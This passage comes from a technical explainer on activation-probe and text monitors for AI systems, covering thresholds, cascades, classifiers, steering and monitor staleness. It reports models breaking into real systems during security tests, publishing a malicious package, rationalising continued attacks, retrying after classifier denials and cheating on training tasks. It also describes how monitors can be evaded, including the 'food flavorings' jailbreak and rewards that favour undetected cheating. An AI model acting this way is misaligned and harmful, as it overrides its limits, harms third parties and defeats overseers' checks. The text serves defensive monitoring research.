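Real errors are not independent, because whatever misleads a probe at one token often misleads it at the next. Without independence, the session's rate can lie anywhere between *p* and *n* × *p*. The Iris probe, for example, flagged 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless sessions. With about 20 labelled chunks per session, as in its training data, independent errors would have flagged about 15% of those sessions, but the probe flagged 5.4%. An operator therefore has to measure the session rate on whole sessions rather than calculate it from the chunk rate.

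Rolling-window probes average over neighbouring tokens, which reduces false alarms. Ant Group's open-source monitor, described in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), gives every token separate scores for the user's intent, the safety of the answer and the risk of false statements. If any one of these scores can raise an alarm, together they will produce more false alarms than a single score would.

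### Rare harm and false alarms

In the earlier example, one session in 100 was harmful and most alarms were false. The share of false alarms grows as harm becomes rarer. Suppose a service handles a million sessions, 100 of them harmful. A probe with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5% checks every session, and a text monitor then checks the sessions the probe flags. The text monitor confirms 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

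| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | About 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Confirmed by the text monitor | About 86 | About 50 | 63% |

Reviewers checking the probe's alarms would find one harmful session in every 57. If the text monitor checked the alarms first, most of those that reached reviewers would be correct. The text monitor would read only about 5,090 sessions, or 0.5% of the total.

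The 1% figure has to be measured on sessions the probe has flagged. The harmless sessions in that group are the ones that look most like attacks, such as lessons on computer security, and they may mislead the text monitor too. If the text monitor confirmed 10% of the false alarms, about 500 would remain and only 15% of the alarms would be correct. It also can't catch the 10 harmful sessions the probe missed.

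### Setting a threshold when errors have different costs

Kramár and colleagues used the weighted error from their comparison of Gemini monitors to set thresholds too, choosing the one that made it lowest:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

They weighted false alarms on ordinary requests at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2. The data for choosing the threshold contained only ordinary requests and short attacks, so the third weight dropped out and the formula became (50 × false alarm rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55. The table applies this formula to three hypothetical thresholds, then repeats the calculation with missed attacks weighted at 1.

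| Threshold | False alarms on ordinary requests | Attacks missed | Weighted error, weight 5 | Weighted error, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 8% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Middle | 0.5% | 20% | **2.3%** | 0.9% |
| High | 0.1% | 35% | 3.3% | **0.8%** |

The middle threshold is best with a weight of 5, and the high one is best with a weight of 1. Kramár and colleagues started with 1 and changed it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. For the probe design they selected, the change raised the false alarm rate on long ordinary requests from 0.4% to 1.2%, but lowered the share of short attacks missed from 17% to 9% and of disguised attacks missed from 70% to 42%.

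These weights apply to error rates, so they don't mean that one false alarm is ten times as bad as one missed attack. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a false alarm rate of 1% affects about 10,000 times as many requests as a miss rate of 1%. Weights of 50 and 5 then make one missed attack count as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If one request in 100 were an attack, it would count as much as about 10. An operator who copies the weights without checking how common attacks are may end up with a very different policy.

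### Setting a false alarm budget

An operator may find it easier to say how many false alarms are tolerable than to put a price on each error. Schirmer and colleagues run the monitor on *n* harmless sequences and choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies:

(false alarms + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ budget

With 199 harmless calibration sequences and a false alarm budget of 5%, the threshold may flag at most nine of the sequences. If new traffic resembles the calibration data, this keeps the false alarm rate within the budget on average over many calibrations, though the rate after any single calibration can exceed it.

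A stronger guarantee requires a minimum number of harmless cases. If a threshold's true false alarm rate is 5%, the chance that it causes no false alarms in *m* independent harmless cases is 0.95ᵐ, which first falls below 5% at *m* = 59. With fewer than 59 cases, having no false alarms isn't enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. The minimum is 299 cases for a budget of 1%, and 598 for the 0.5% in the million-session example. With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold has to be set at the highest harmless score, which may be too high to catch any attacks.

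Schirmer and colleagues tested single thresholds on mathematical solutions and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. False alarms stayed within the allowed limit. The monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, much earlier than a more complicated statistical method did. However, one version of that method caught more wrong solutions when few false alarms were allowed.

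The quality of the score mattered a great deal. With a budget of about 30%, a separate model that checked each step of the solution caught over 90% of the wrong answers, while the solving model's own token probabilities, which take almost no compute to capture, caught about half.

### Alarms that come too late

A monitor can flag the right session and still be too late to prevent the harm. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied this with repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. A loop does far less damage than a password theft, but it starts at a definite token, so they could measure how long before or after that point each first alarm came. They set the thresholds so that at most 5% of healthy answers in the calibration data raised any alarm.

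AUROC was a poor guide to timing. A rule that fired only when an answer reached the limit of 4,096 tokens had an almost perfect AUROC, because every looping answer reaches the limit, but it gave no warning. On Apertus-8B, an open model, probes at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before a loop as the probe at the worst.

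On Apertus and Llama 3.1 8B, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop, but on Mistral-7B it came after the loop had started. A monitor that fires at random will sometimes fire before a failure, but on all three models the probes gave early warnings more often than random alarms did. An operator who needs to stop an agent in time should compare probes by when they first fire at the threshold in use.

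### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap monitor on everything and a more expensive one on selected cases. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested uses two thresholds, *t*₀ and *t*₁:

| Probe's score | Decision |
|---|---|
| *t*₀ or lower | Harmless |
| Between *t*₀ and *t*₁ | Ask the language model |
| *t*₁ or higher | Harmful |

To find the best thresholds, they sort labelled cases by the probe's score and start by sending all of them to the language model. They then move cases to the probe from both ends of the list, each time choosing the end that adds less error per call to the language model avoided. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right about a case that the language model gets wrong.

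The cascade beat both the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash by the widest margin when Flash judged about 8% of cases, though an appendix lists the share as about 3% for the same setting. The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the cascade may not be more accurate than Flash. The saving is much clearer, since another setting had a lower measured error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

An operator whose budget falls between two settings could choose between them at random for each request. Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by resending a request until it got through. An operator who uses the setting with the lowest error doesn't need to choose at random.

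For their high-stakes probe, McKenzie and colleagues instead sent a text monitor the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the probe's and monitor's scores. With one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor, sending 40% of the conversations worked as well as using that monitor on all of them. Even a text monitor that did worse than the probe improved the combined result, which suggests that the probe and the monitor make different mistakes.

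Centring the checks on the median score made sense for their test data, half of which was high-stakes. In traffic where one session in 10,000 is harmful, the median session is harmless, so checking sessions near it would waste nearly all the effort. The uncertain cases would have scores near the top of the range.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are monitors trained on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what Claude may help with. They mainly guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The version that Anthropic presented in January 2026 handles each exchange in three steps:

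1. A linear probe reads activations from all of Claude's layers while Claude writes its answer.
2. If the probe's score crosses a low threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the question and the answer together.
3. The system combines both scores and refuses to continue if the result is too high:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

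For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of −0.25. If the system refused exchanges above 0, this one would continue, although the probe alone would have stopped it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the probe's threshold can be low because a harmless exchange that it flags gets a closer check instead of a refusal.

Reading both sides of an exchange helps catch disguised answers. Attackers had told Claude to call chemicals "food flavorings", which looked innocent to a classifier that read only the answer. Combining the probe's score with the classifier's helps because they share fewer errors than two text classifiers do.

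*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the final system with three earlier designs:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the oldest design | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
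| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

A short calculation explains most of the last saving in computation. The small classifier used about a third as much computation as the larger one and passed on about 10% of exchanges, so the two together used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much per exchange as the larger classifier alone. The probe uses almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of exchanges, which reduces that figure to about 0.055, or about an eighth of what the two classifiers used. Anthropic puts the total at about 1% of extra computation for Claude Opus 4.

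The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The system ran in shadow mode, alongside the live service. At these rates, the probe would escalate about 55,000 of every million queries, and the system would refuse about 500. The 0.05% refusal rate includes justified refusals, so false alarms affected at most 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 2025 system's 0.38%. In the table, however, the refusal rate is only about a third lower than the oldest design's 0.073%, and it is higher than either intermediate design's, so moving to the probe mainly saved computation.

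Real traffic doesn't show how many attacks the system missed, because nobody has labelled it all, so Anthropic paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious jailbreak and no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. At the rate measured for the two text classifiers, the same number of attempts would have produced between one and two serious jailbreaks. The result is good, but the difference is too small to prove that the new system is harder to break than the previous one.

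### An audit of alarm policies

Google and Anthropic tested complete rules for raising alarms, but many probe studies report little more than an AUROC. In an audit from October 2026, Gao checked whether probes that score well on AUROC also produce usable alarms. The audit covers the three tasks already described (high-stakes conversations, refusals and planted instructions) and a fourth, predicting whether a web agent will fail at its task. Gao chose thresholds for false alarm budgets of 5% and 10% without using the test results and required at least 80% recall, but none of the four monitors passed.

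On the planted-instruction task, the thresholds produced too many false alarms on new cases. With a false-alarm budget of 10%, the activation monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%) and the text monitor in 20%. A result this far above the budget would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time, and the model and monitoring software hadn't changed, so the new cases probably differed from those used for calibration.

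Averages also hid large differences between kinds of work. All the successful detections at the 5% budget came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. The text monitor's false alarm rate there was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall.

On the web-agent task, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but there were only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-alarm budget. Gao therefore set no threshold and reported no result. A monitor without a threshold never raises an alarm, so reporting a false-alarm rate of 0% would have looked like a success.

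The choice of unit also affected the results. Gao ran each planted-instruction case ten times and treated the ten attempts as one unit, as an operator might if the agent can retry a task. At the 5% budget, the text monitor's recall was 5%. When Gao recalibrated it and counted only the first attempt, recall was 36%. These figures show that a result for an agent that retries can't be applied to one that doesn't, but they don't show that retries make the monitor worse, because they cover different sets of harmful cases.

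Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can lead to a worse alarm. In the refusal task, Gao retrained a probe to do well at low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A similar attempt for the 5% budget failed, reducing recall from 72% to 57%.

Gao proposes that developers settle eight points before they test an alarm. For the shop's agent, they might choose:

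| Point | Choice for the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Target: what the monitor predicts | The agent sends customers' passwords to an outside server |
| Observability: what a text monitor could read at that moment | The full transcript up to the proposed edit |
| Identity: which cases count as the same | Sessions for the same task, which must not appear in both training and test data |
| Timing: when the monitor gives its score | Before the edit takes effect |
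| Unit: what one alarm interrupts | One session |
| Comparator: what the monitor has to beat | A capable text monitor with the same transcript |
| Calibration: how the developers set the threshold | A fixed rule, applied to new harmless sessions |
| Cost: what the monitor and its alarms use up | Computing, delay, reviewers' time and interrupted work |

Gao then sorts results into three levels of evidence. At the lowest level, a probe can predict the target from activations in new cases. At the middle level, it also outperforms the chosen text monitor. At the highest level, with a threshold fixed in advance, the alarm stays within its false alarm limit and catches enough harmful cases. The monitors for high-stakes conversations and refusals reached the middle level, while both agent monitors reached only the lowest.

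Gao points out that the audit doesn't show that activation monitors generally fail. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. The planted-instruction test covered a single type of attack and had 38 harmful cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set. The 80% requirement was Gao's own choice, and a lower figure might be enough for a probe that only selects sessions for a second check. Gao also didn't measure reviewers' time or the disruption caused by stopping harmless work, so an alarm could meet the audit's error limits and still not be worth using.

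## What the system does when an alarm is raised

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system does next. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the probe alone raised about 5,000 false alarms. Logging them would take almost no resources. Having a person review each one for five minutes would take about 417 hours. Suspending the sessions would cut off about 5,000 innocent users.

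### Responses from mild to strong

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | A little storage, and an innocent user marked as suspicious | Yes, by deleting the entry |
| Ask a person to review the case | Minutes of work, and a stranger reads the conversation | No, but the user's work continues |
| Send the request to another model | A slower or weaker answer | Yes, by running the original model |
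| Hold a tool call (an action such as an edit or a command) | A delay | Yes, by releasing the call |
| Stop generation | A cut-off answer | Mostly, though a second attempt may differ |
| Suspend the session | Interrupted work, perhaps for a whole company | Only partly, because the lost time is gone |

The first two responses don't prevent the harm that triggered the alarm unless the reviewer is faster than the agent. They suit uncertain alarms and harms that build up slowly. The third works only if the other model is less able or less willing to do the harmful task.

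Being able to undo the agent's action matters as much as being able to undo the response. The online shop can restore an edited file from a backup, but it can't take back passwords once a thief has them. The shop could therefore let its agent edit files freely during an alarm and hold only the steps that put new code into use or contact an outside server.

An operator can also combine responses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment during security tests. When the classifier flags an attempt, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a test by mistake does little harm, so a strong automatic response makes sense there.

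### Inline and asynchronous monitors

A monitor can prevent an action only if its score arrives in time. An inline monitor runs on the generation path, so the model can't continue until the monitor has finished. An asynchronous monitor reads copies from a queue while the model keeps writing. Undercurrent, the open-source library by Khatri, supports both, and gives a formula for the delay that inline monitors add to each token:

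added time ≈ Σ *m* × (*t*copy + *t*probe)

The sum runs over all inline monitors. For each one, *m* is the number of activations it reads per token, *t*copy is the time to copy one activation to the host, and *t*probe is the time to score it. Suppose copying an activation takes 0.05 milliseconds. A monitor that reads one layer and takes 0.16 milliseconds to score it adds 0.21 milliseconds per token. Another that reads four layers and takes 0.02 milliseconds to score each adds 0.28. Together they add 0.49 milliseconds per token, or about 0.2 seconds to a 400-token edit.

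The delay doesn't depend directly on the size of the watched model, so it matters most when the model is fast. In Khatri's test with GPT-2 on a laptop, eight small neural-network probes took 1.28 milliseconds per token, 2.7% of the 47 milliseconds the model needed. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B needed about 7 milliseconds per token on an H100, so the same delay would be 18% of its time. Khatri has not yet measured the delay on a GPU.

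An inline monitor can also hang or crash, so the operator may set a time limit. If the limit passes without a score, the system applies one of two rules:

- **Fail open:** the model continues without the check. Khatri recommends this for monitors of quality.
- **Fail closed:** the system stops the request. Khatri recommends this for safety checks where unchecked output would be worse than a cut-off answer.

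An attacker who can overload the monitor could exploit either rule, getting an unchecked answer from a system that fails open or shutting other users out of one that fails closed.

A stuck monitor that fails open could delay a 400-token edit by 100 seconds under a 250-millisecond limit, because the limit restarts at every token. Undercurrent therefore includes a circuit breaker, which counts consecutive timeouts and errors, even across requests. After five, it logs a warning, raises a flag and returns the monitor to the default mode, which has no time limit. This keeps a slow fail-closed monitor from ending one request after another, but each token may then wait longer than the old limit allowed. Operators should test this case before relying on the breaker.

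### Why a stop arrives late

In vLLM, even an inline alarm can't stop the model immediately, because the engine schedules a whole step for all active requests before it checks for cancellations. Khatri warns that a flagged request will therefore produce at least one more token after the step that triggered the alarm, and a few more under heavy load. If the engine and the monitor run in separate processes, passing the activations between them can add a delay of up to one more step.

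In vLLM, waiting for one request's monitor delays the whole batch, because all requests in a batch move forward together. If 64 users share a batch and one user's monitor takes 250 milliseconds, all 64 wait, for a combined 16 seconds. Khatri's documentation advises against timed waits when many users share the engine, and recommends asynchronous monitors or the default inline mode instead.

For a chatbot, it seldom matters if one more token gets through before the system acts on an alarm, though text already on the user's screen can't be recalled. An operator who needs a stricter guarantee can hold back each token until the monitor has scored it, as Alfano and colleagues did when they tested the Iris probe.

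A late token matters even less for a tool call, because the model only writes the call and separate software carries it out once the text is complete. An asynchronous monitor can therefore prevent the action if that software waits for the monitor's result. When a request ends, Undercurrent gives an asynchronous monitor up to 30 seconds by default to work through its queue before it reports a final verdict. The verdict doesn't cover any activations the queue has dropped.

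### Holding the shop agent's edit

Suppose the shop's agent writes one token every 7 milliseconds and its edit is 400 tokens long. From alarm to held tool call, the steps might be:

1. The engine processes the user's request for a "diagnostic" function. At the word "server", the hook after layer 20 copies the activation, and the probe scores it 0.93, above the threshold of 0.8.
2. The system marks the session and sends the transcript to a text monitor. The agent starts writing its edit.
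3. After 2 seconds, the text monitor confirms that the function would send passwords to an outside server.
4. After 2.8 seconds, the edit is complete. The software that would apply it finds the confirmed alarm and holds the edit.
5. A reviewer reads the request and the edit, then releases the edit, refuses it or suspends the session.

If the text monitor had cleared the alarm in step 3, the user wouldn't have noticed any delay. A false alarm that reached the reviewer might delay the user by ten minutes. Stopping generation at step 1 would have saved less than 3 seconds of computation but left the reviewer with no edit to judge.

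Harmful instructions can come from sources other than the user, such as a web page that tells the agent to send the passwords. Ko and colleagues include a probe for this case in vLLM Hook. The probe reads the last token before the agent acts and estimates the chance that the next action will follow an instruction hidden in a tool's results.

### When the agent tries again

If the system refuses an agent's action, the agent can try another. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left them connected. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents to find out which of its monitors would have stopped them.

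The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks each proposed action before it runs. If the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and can choose a different action.

| Incident | Actions denied | What the model did after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | 66% | Often tried a similar action, which the classifier denied again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the company |
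| An internal research model broke into outside systems | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do. If denials were independent, the chance that any three consecutive actions would trigger this rule would be 29% at a denial rate of 66%, but only 0.03% at a rate of 7%. Real denials tend to cluster, which makes three in a row more likely, but the rule may still fail to involve a person when the classifier misses most of the attack. Counting denials over the whole session would help, since a 7% denial rate would produce about 35 denials in 500 actions.

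Anthropic also replayed the incidents with the cyber classifiers that protect its public models. These flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. They would have stopped all three incidents, but they are too strict to use in authorised security tests, where nearly every action resembles an attack. Anthropic keeps both kinds of classifier off in such tests because they flag so much.

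### Hooks that write

A hook can also respond to an alarm by changing the activation, so that the model gives a safer answer instead of none. vLLM Hook has a worker for this kind of steering. The usual method computes a direction *v* much as Goodfire did for reward hacking, by subtracting the average activation in unwanted examples from the average in wanted ones. It then adds this direction to the activation:

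new *h* = *h* + α × *v*

Here *h* is the activation at the chosen layer, and α sets the strength. Steering every token this way can make ordinary answers worse. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which steers only when a check detects a chosen condition, such as a harmful request. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes the rule as adding *v* if the cosine similarity between the activation and a "condition vector" exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.

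Suppose the condition vector is (1, 0), the threshold is 0.7, *v* is (−1, 2) and α is 1.5. An activation of (4, 3) has a similarity of 4/5 = 0.8, so the hook changes it to (2.5, 6). An activation of (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6, so the hook leaves it unchanged.

CAST usually makes this decision once. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) notes that the official software checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt, to save computation. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which presents a method called DSAS, adds that the steering then stays on for the entire answer. One false alarm therefore affects every token that follows, and a danger that first appears in the model's answer goes unnoticed. DSAS instead uses a probe's output to set the steering strength, so weak signs of harm cause only slight steering.

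*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a finer control. When CAST or DSAS detects a problem, GAPS changes only the numbers in the activation that reliably differ between wanted and unwanted examples and whose current values look more like the unwanted ones. The table gives the paper's results for Gemma-3 4B on prompts that tend to produce toxic text.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Average probability of the correct answer on MMLU | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
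|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 0.586 | 16.06 |
| CAST | 3.70% | 0.570 | 15.88 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 0.569 | 15.70 |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 0.573 | 15.76 |

MMLU tests general knowledge, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Adding GAPS to DSAS reduced toxic continuations to 0.48% under the same limit on lost ability. The side effects are small partly because Fereidouni and colleagues compared the methods at settings that kept them small. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of the damage that changing activations can cause, likewise sets the strength of the change to maximize refusals without harming the meaning of answers too much.

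Side effects are much larger when the condition is wrong. *AlphaSteer* (2025) tested CAST on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell to 0% on every model. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST's threshold classified most of the problems as harmful, so the model refused to solve them. A developer who tested only harmful requests and ordinary conversation would have missed this.

With a stricter condition, the system makes fewer such mistakes but also steers fewer harmful answers. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* reports that CAST caused no loss of ability on Gemma 2 2B but reduced toxicity little, because the steering often did not switch on. On the small Qwen 2.5 1.5B, CAST reduced both knowledge and fluency.

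*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) adds a check for unfamiliar prompts. The check weakens the steering when a prompt has little in common with the examples used to build the steering, and turns it off when the prompt is less familiar than any of those examples. This might prevent the failure on mathematics, but an attacker could avoid the steering by writing a strange enough prompt.

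Steering gives the user an answer instead of an error message, so a false alarm may go unnoticed even if the answer is worse. Operators should therefore log every intervention. Steering also changes the activations in later layers, so a probe there may need retraining. A probe in an earlier layer mostly avoids this problem.

### Keeping an activation within limits

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a gentler rule, called activation capping. Its researchers found a direction *v* that separates a model's usual helpful persona from other characters it can play. Some jailbreaks work by moving the model away from that persona, and conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness can do so without any attack. The hook changes an activation only if its value along *v* falls below a minimum τ:

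new *h* = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

If *v* is (1, 0) and τ is 4, an activation of (2, 5) becomes (4, 5), while (6, 5) stays the same. The formula is both the monitor and the response, since the same measurement detects the problem and determines the size of the correction.

The researchers tested capping with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character. The best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers needed to cap several neighbouring layers at once: 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set τ at the 25th percentile of values from a large collection of answers, which was close to the average for the usual persona.

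The capping settings were chosen using the same kinds of test that measured their benefit, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded in 65% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. A 60% reduction would still let 26% to 35% succeed, so capping can't replace a monitor that stops harmful answers.

### Pausing training and repairing tasks

An alarm can also lead developers to change how they train a model. Anthropic reports several examples from 2026. In February, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, restarted from an earlier version and changed the tasks that had taught these habits.

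By spring, automated checks were flagging faulty training tasks faster than people could review them. Anthropic froze changes to its tasks for about a month in April. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as loopholes that rewarded cheating, and returned those tasks to training only after they were fixed. After the security incidents came to light in July, it also paused riskier training tasks for several weeks.

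The signs that led to the February rollback were in the model's writing, so developers don't need hooks to respond this way. A probe for reward hacking could feed the same process and score every training run. A false alarm might waste days of computing or the time of the people who maintain the task, but it wouldn't interrupt any user.

Ignoring a correct alarm can be worse. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems as false positives, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. To test the effect of such tasks, it deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to complete its task. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree in those simulations.

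### Investigating an incident

After an incident, developers want to know why the model acted as it did. They could save one layer's activations for the 1,000 tokens around every alarm, in case they later lose the model or the transcript. For a model the size of Llama 70B, this would take only about 16 MB per alarm. But the most informative experiments require running the model again.

Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 shows how much examining a model's internals can add. The model tried to plant code on its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

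Most of the evidence for this came from text and reruns. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. In reruns, subtle evidence that the internet was real made little difference to the model's behavior, but after an unambiguous statement that it was attacking a live public system, it never uploaded the package by the original route.

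Anthropic then used two tools, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) and the T-lens, to compare the model's activations with its words. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

| Test on Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| T-lens: signs of words such as "perhaps" where the model called its environment simulated | 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar text |
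| NLA: signs that the environment was real, in actions where the model called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) |
| NLA: repeated signs of rationalisation when the model told questioners that its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) |

For the second test, Anthropic counted only cases where the nearby text didn't question the simulation, since otherwise the NLA might have been repeating the text. For the third, Anthropic decoded each answer five times and required at least ten suspicious tokens in three of the five attempts.

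Anthropic says these results only "weakly suggest" a gap between the model's statements and its internal state. NLAs often invent details, so the 19% would be more informative if compared with the rate from sessions where the environment really was simulated. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" might also just summarise what the model was writing. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience with them. Here, activations supported a conclusion that researchers had already reached using other methods.

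The investigation also exposed a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's offline text monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. A text monitor that checks a probe's alarms should therefore also judge the agent's actions without seeing the agent's reasoning, or it may dismiss correct alarms.

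A similar incident occurred at AISI in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* states that AISI's security team first noticed unusual data leaving its systems, so the alarm came from the network rather than from the model's text or activations.

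Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model often attacked even when it stated, if asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They warn that invalid justifications in a model's reasoning could make monitoring and later investigation harder.

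### Monitor scores as a training reward

If a monitor can detect bad behaviour, developers could use its score to train the behaviour away. A simple version subtracts the score from the usual reward:

reward = task score − β × monitor score

The constant β sets the size of the penalty. The main argument for the penalty is that it could prevent harm instead of blocking it afterwards. An activation monitor might also penalise cheating that the finished work doesn't show, such as when a program passes its tests only because the model found the answers. Since probes take little compute, developers could apply the penalty throughout training, whereas human review would be far too slow.

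The main argument against it is that a model can lower the monitor's score in two ways, by behaving better or by misbehaving in a form that the monitor misses. Suppose β is 1:

| What the model does | Task score | Monitor score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cheats in the usual way | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cheats in a way the monitor misses | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.8** |

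The penalty makes honest work earn more than ordinary cheating, but cheating that doesn't raise an alarm earns the most. If the model ever cheats this way during training, reinforcement learning will make the behavior more common. The developers would then see fewer alarms and might conclude that they had solved the problem. They would also have weakened the monitor they need after release.

Anthropic tries not to train on a model's written reasoning because this could teach the model to hide what it is doing. In 2026, it discovered that some training runs had trained on it by accident. When Anthropic built a classifier to detect escapes during training, it also adjusted the classifier to avoid rewarding the model for evading detection.

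Supporters of training on activations can reply that a model may find it harder to hide an internal signal than to change a few written words, particularly if it needs the same information to do the task. How well this difficulty protects a monitor probably depends on the model, the monitor and the amount of training. Developers could check by keeping a second, independent monitor out of the reward. If the first monitor's alarms disappear while the second's continue, the model has probably learned to evade the first. But two probes that read similar activations may fail together, so the second check should use different evidence, such as tests with the loophole closed.

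Discarding flagged runs is safer than penalising them, but training still reinforces the kinds of cheating that the probe misses. If the probe flags 90 of 100 cheating runs, the other 10 still earn full reward. Repairing the task removes that reward for all 100, provided the repair closes every loophole they used.

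## Keeping a monitor accurate when the model changes

Suppose the company behind the online shop's agent releases a new version of the model, and the shop keeps its probe and its threshold of 0.8. The new activations still contain 4,096 numbers, so the probe would still produce scores without any error message. But the scores may no longer mean the same thing, because the probe's weights fit the way the old model arranged its activations. Researchers call a monitor "stale" when it has become less accurate because the model changed.

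### Why a probe fits one version of a model

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and its score measures how far an activation extends in that direction. Fine-tuning, compression or a new release can move the activations. Suppose they have only two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the probe's weights are (1, 0), so the score is just *x*. The threshold is 9. If an update rotates every activation clockwise by about 16°, the score becomes:

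new score = 0.96*x* + 0.28*y*

A counterclockwise rotation changes the plus sign to a minus.

| Activation before the update | Old score | After clockwise rotation | After counterclockwise rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (10, 5) | 10, flagged | 11.0, flagged | 8.2, missed |
| Harmless request (8, 5) | 8, not flagged | 9.1, flagged | 6.3, not flagged |

The harmful request always scores higher than the harmless one, but one rotation causes a false alarm and the other a missed attack. Both rotations preserve the information the probe needs. After the clockwise rotation, for example, a probe with weights (0.96, −0.28) would give the original scores.

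Real updates can rotate activations further than this. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have had only the first stage of training, and applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test.

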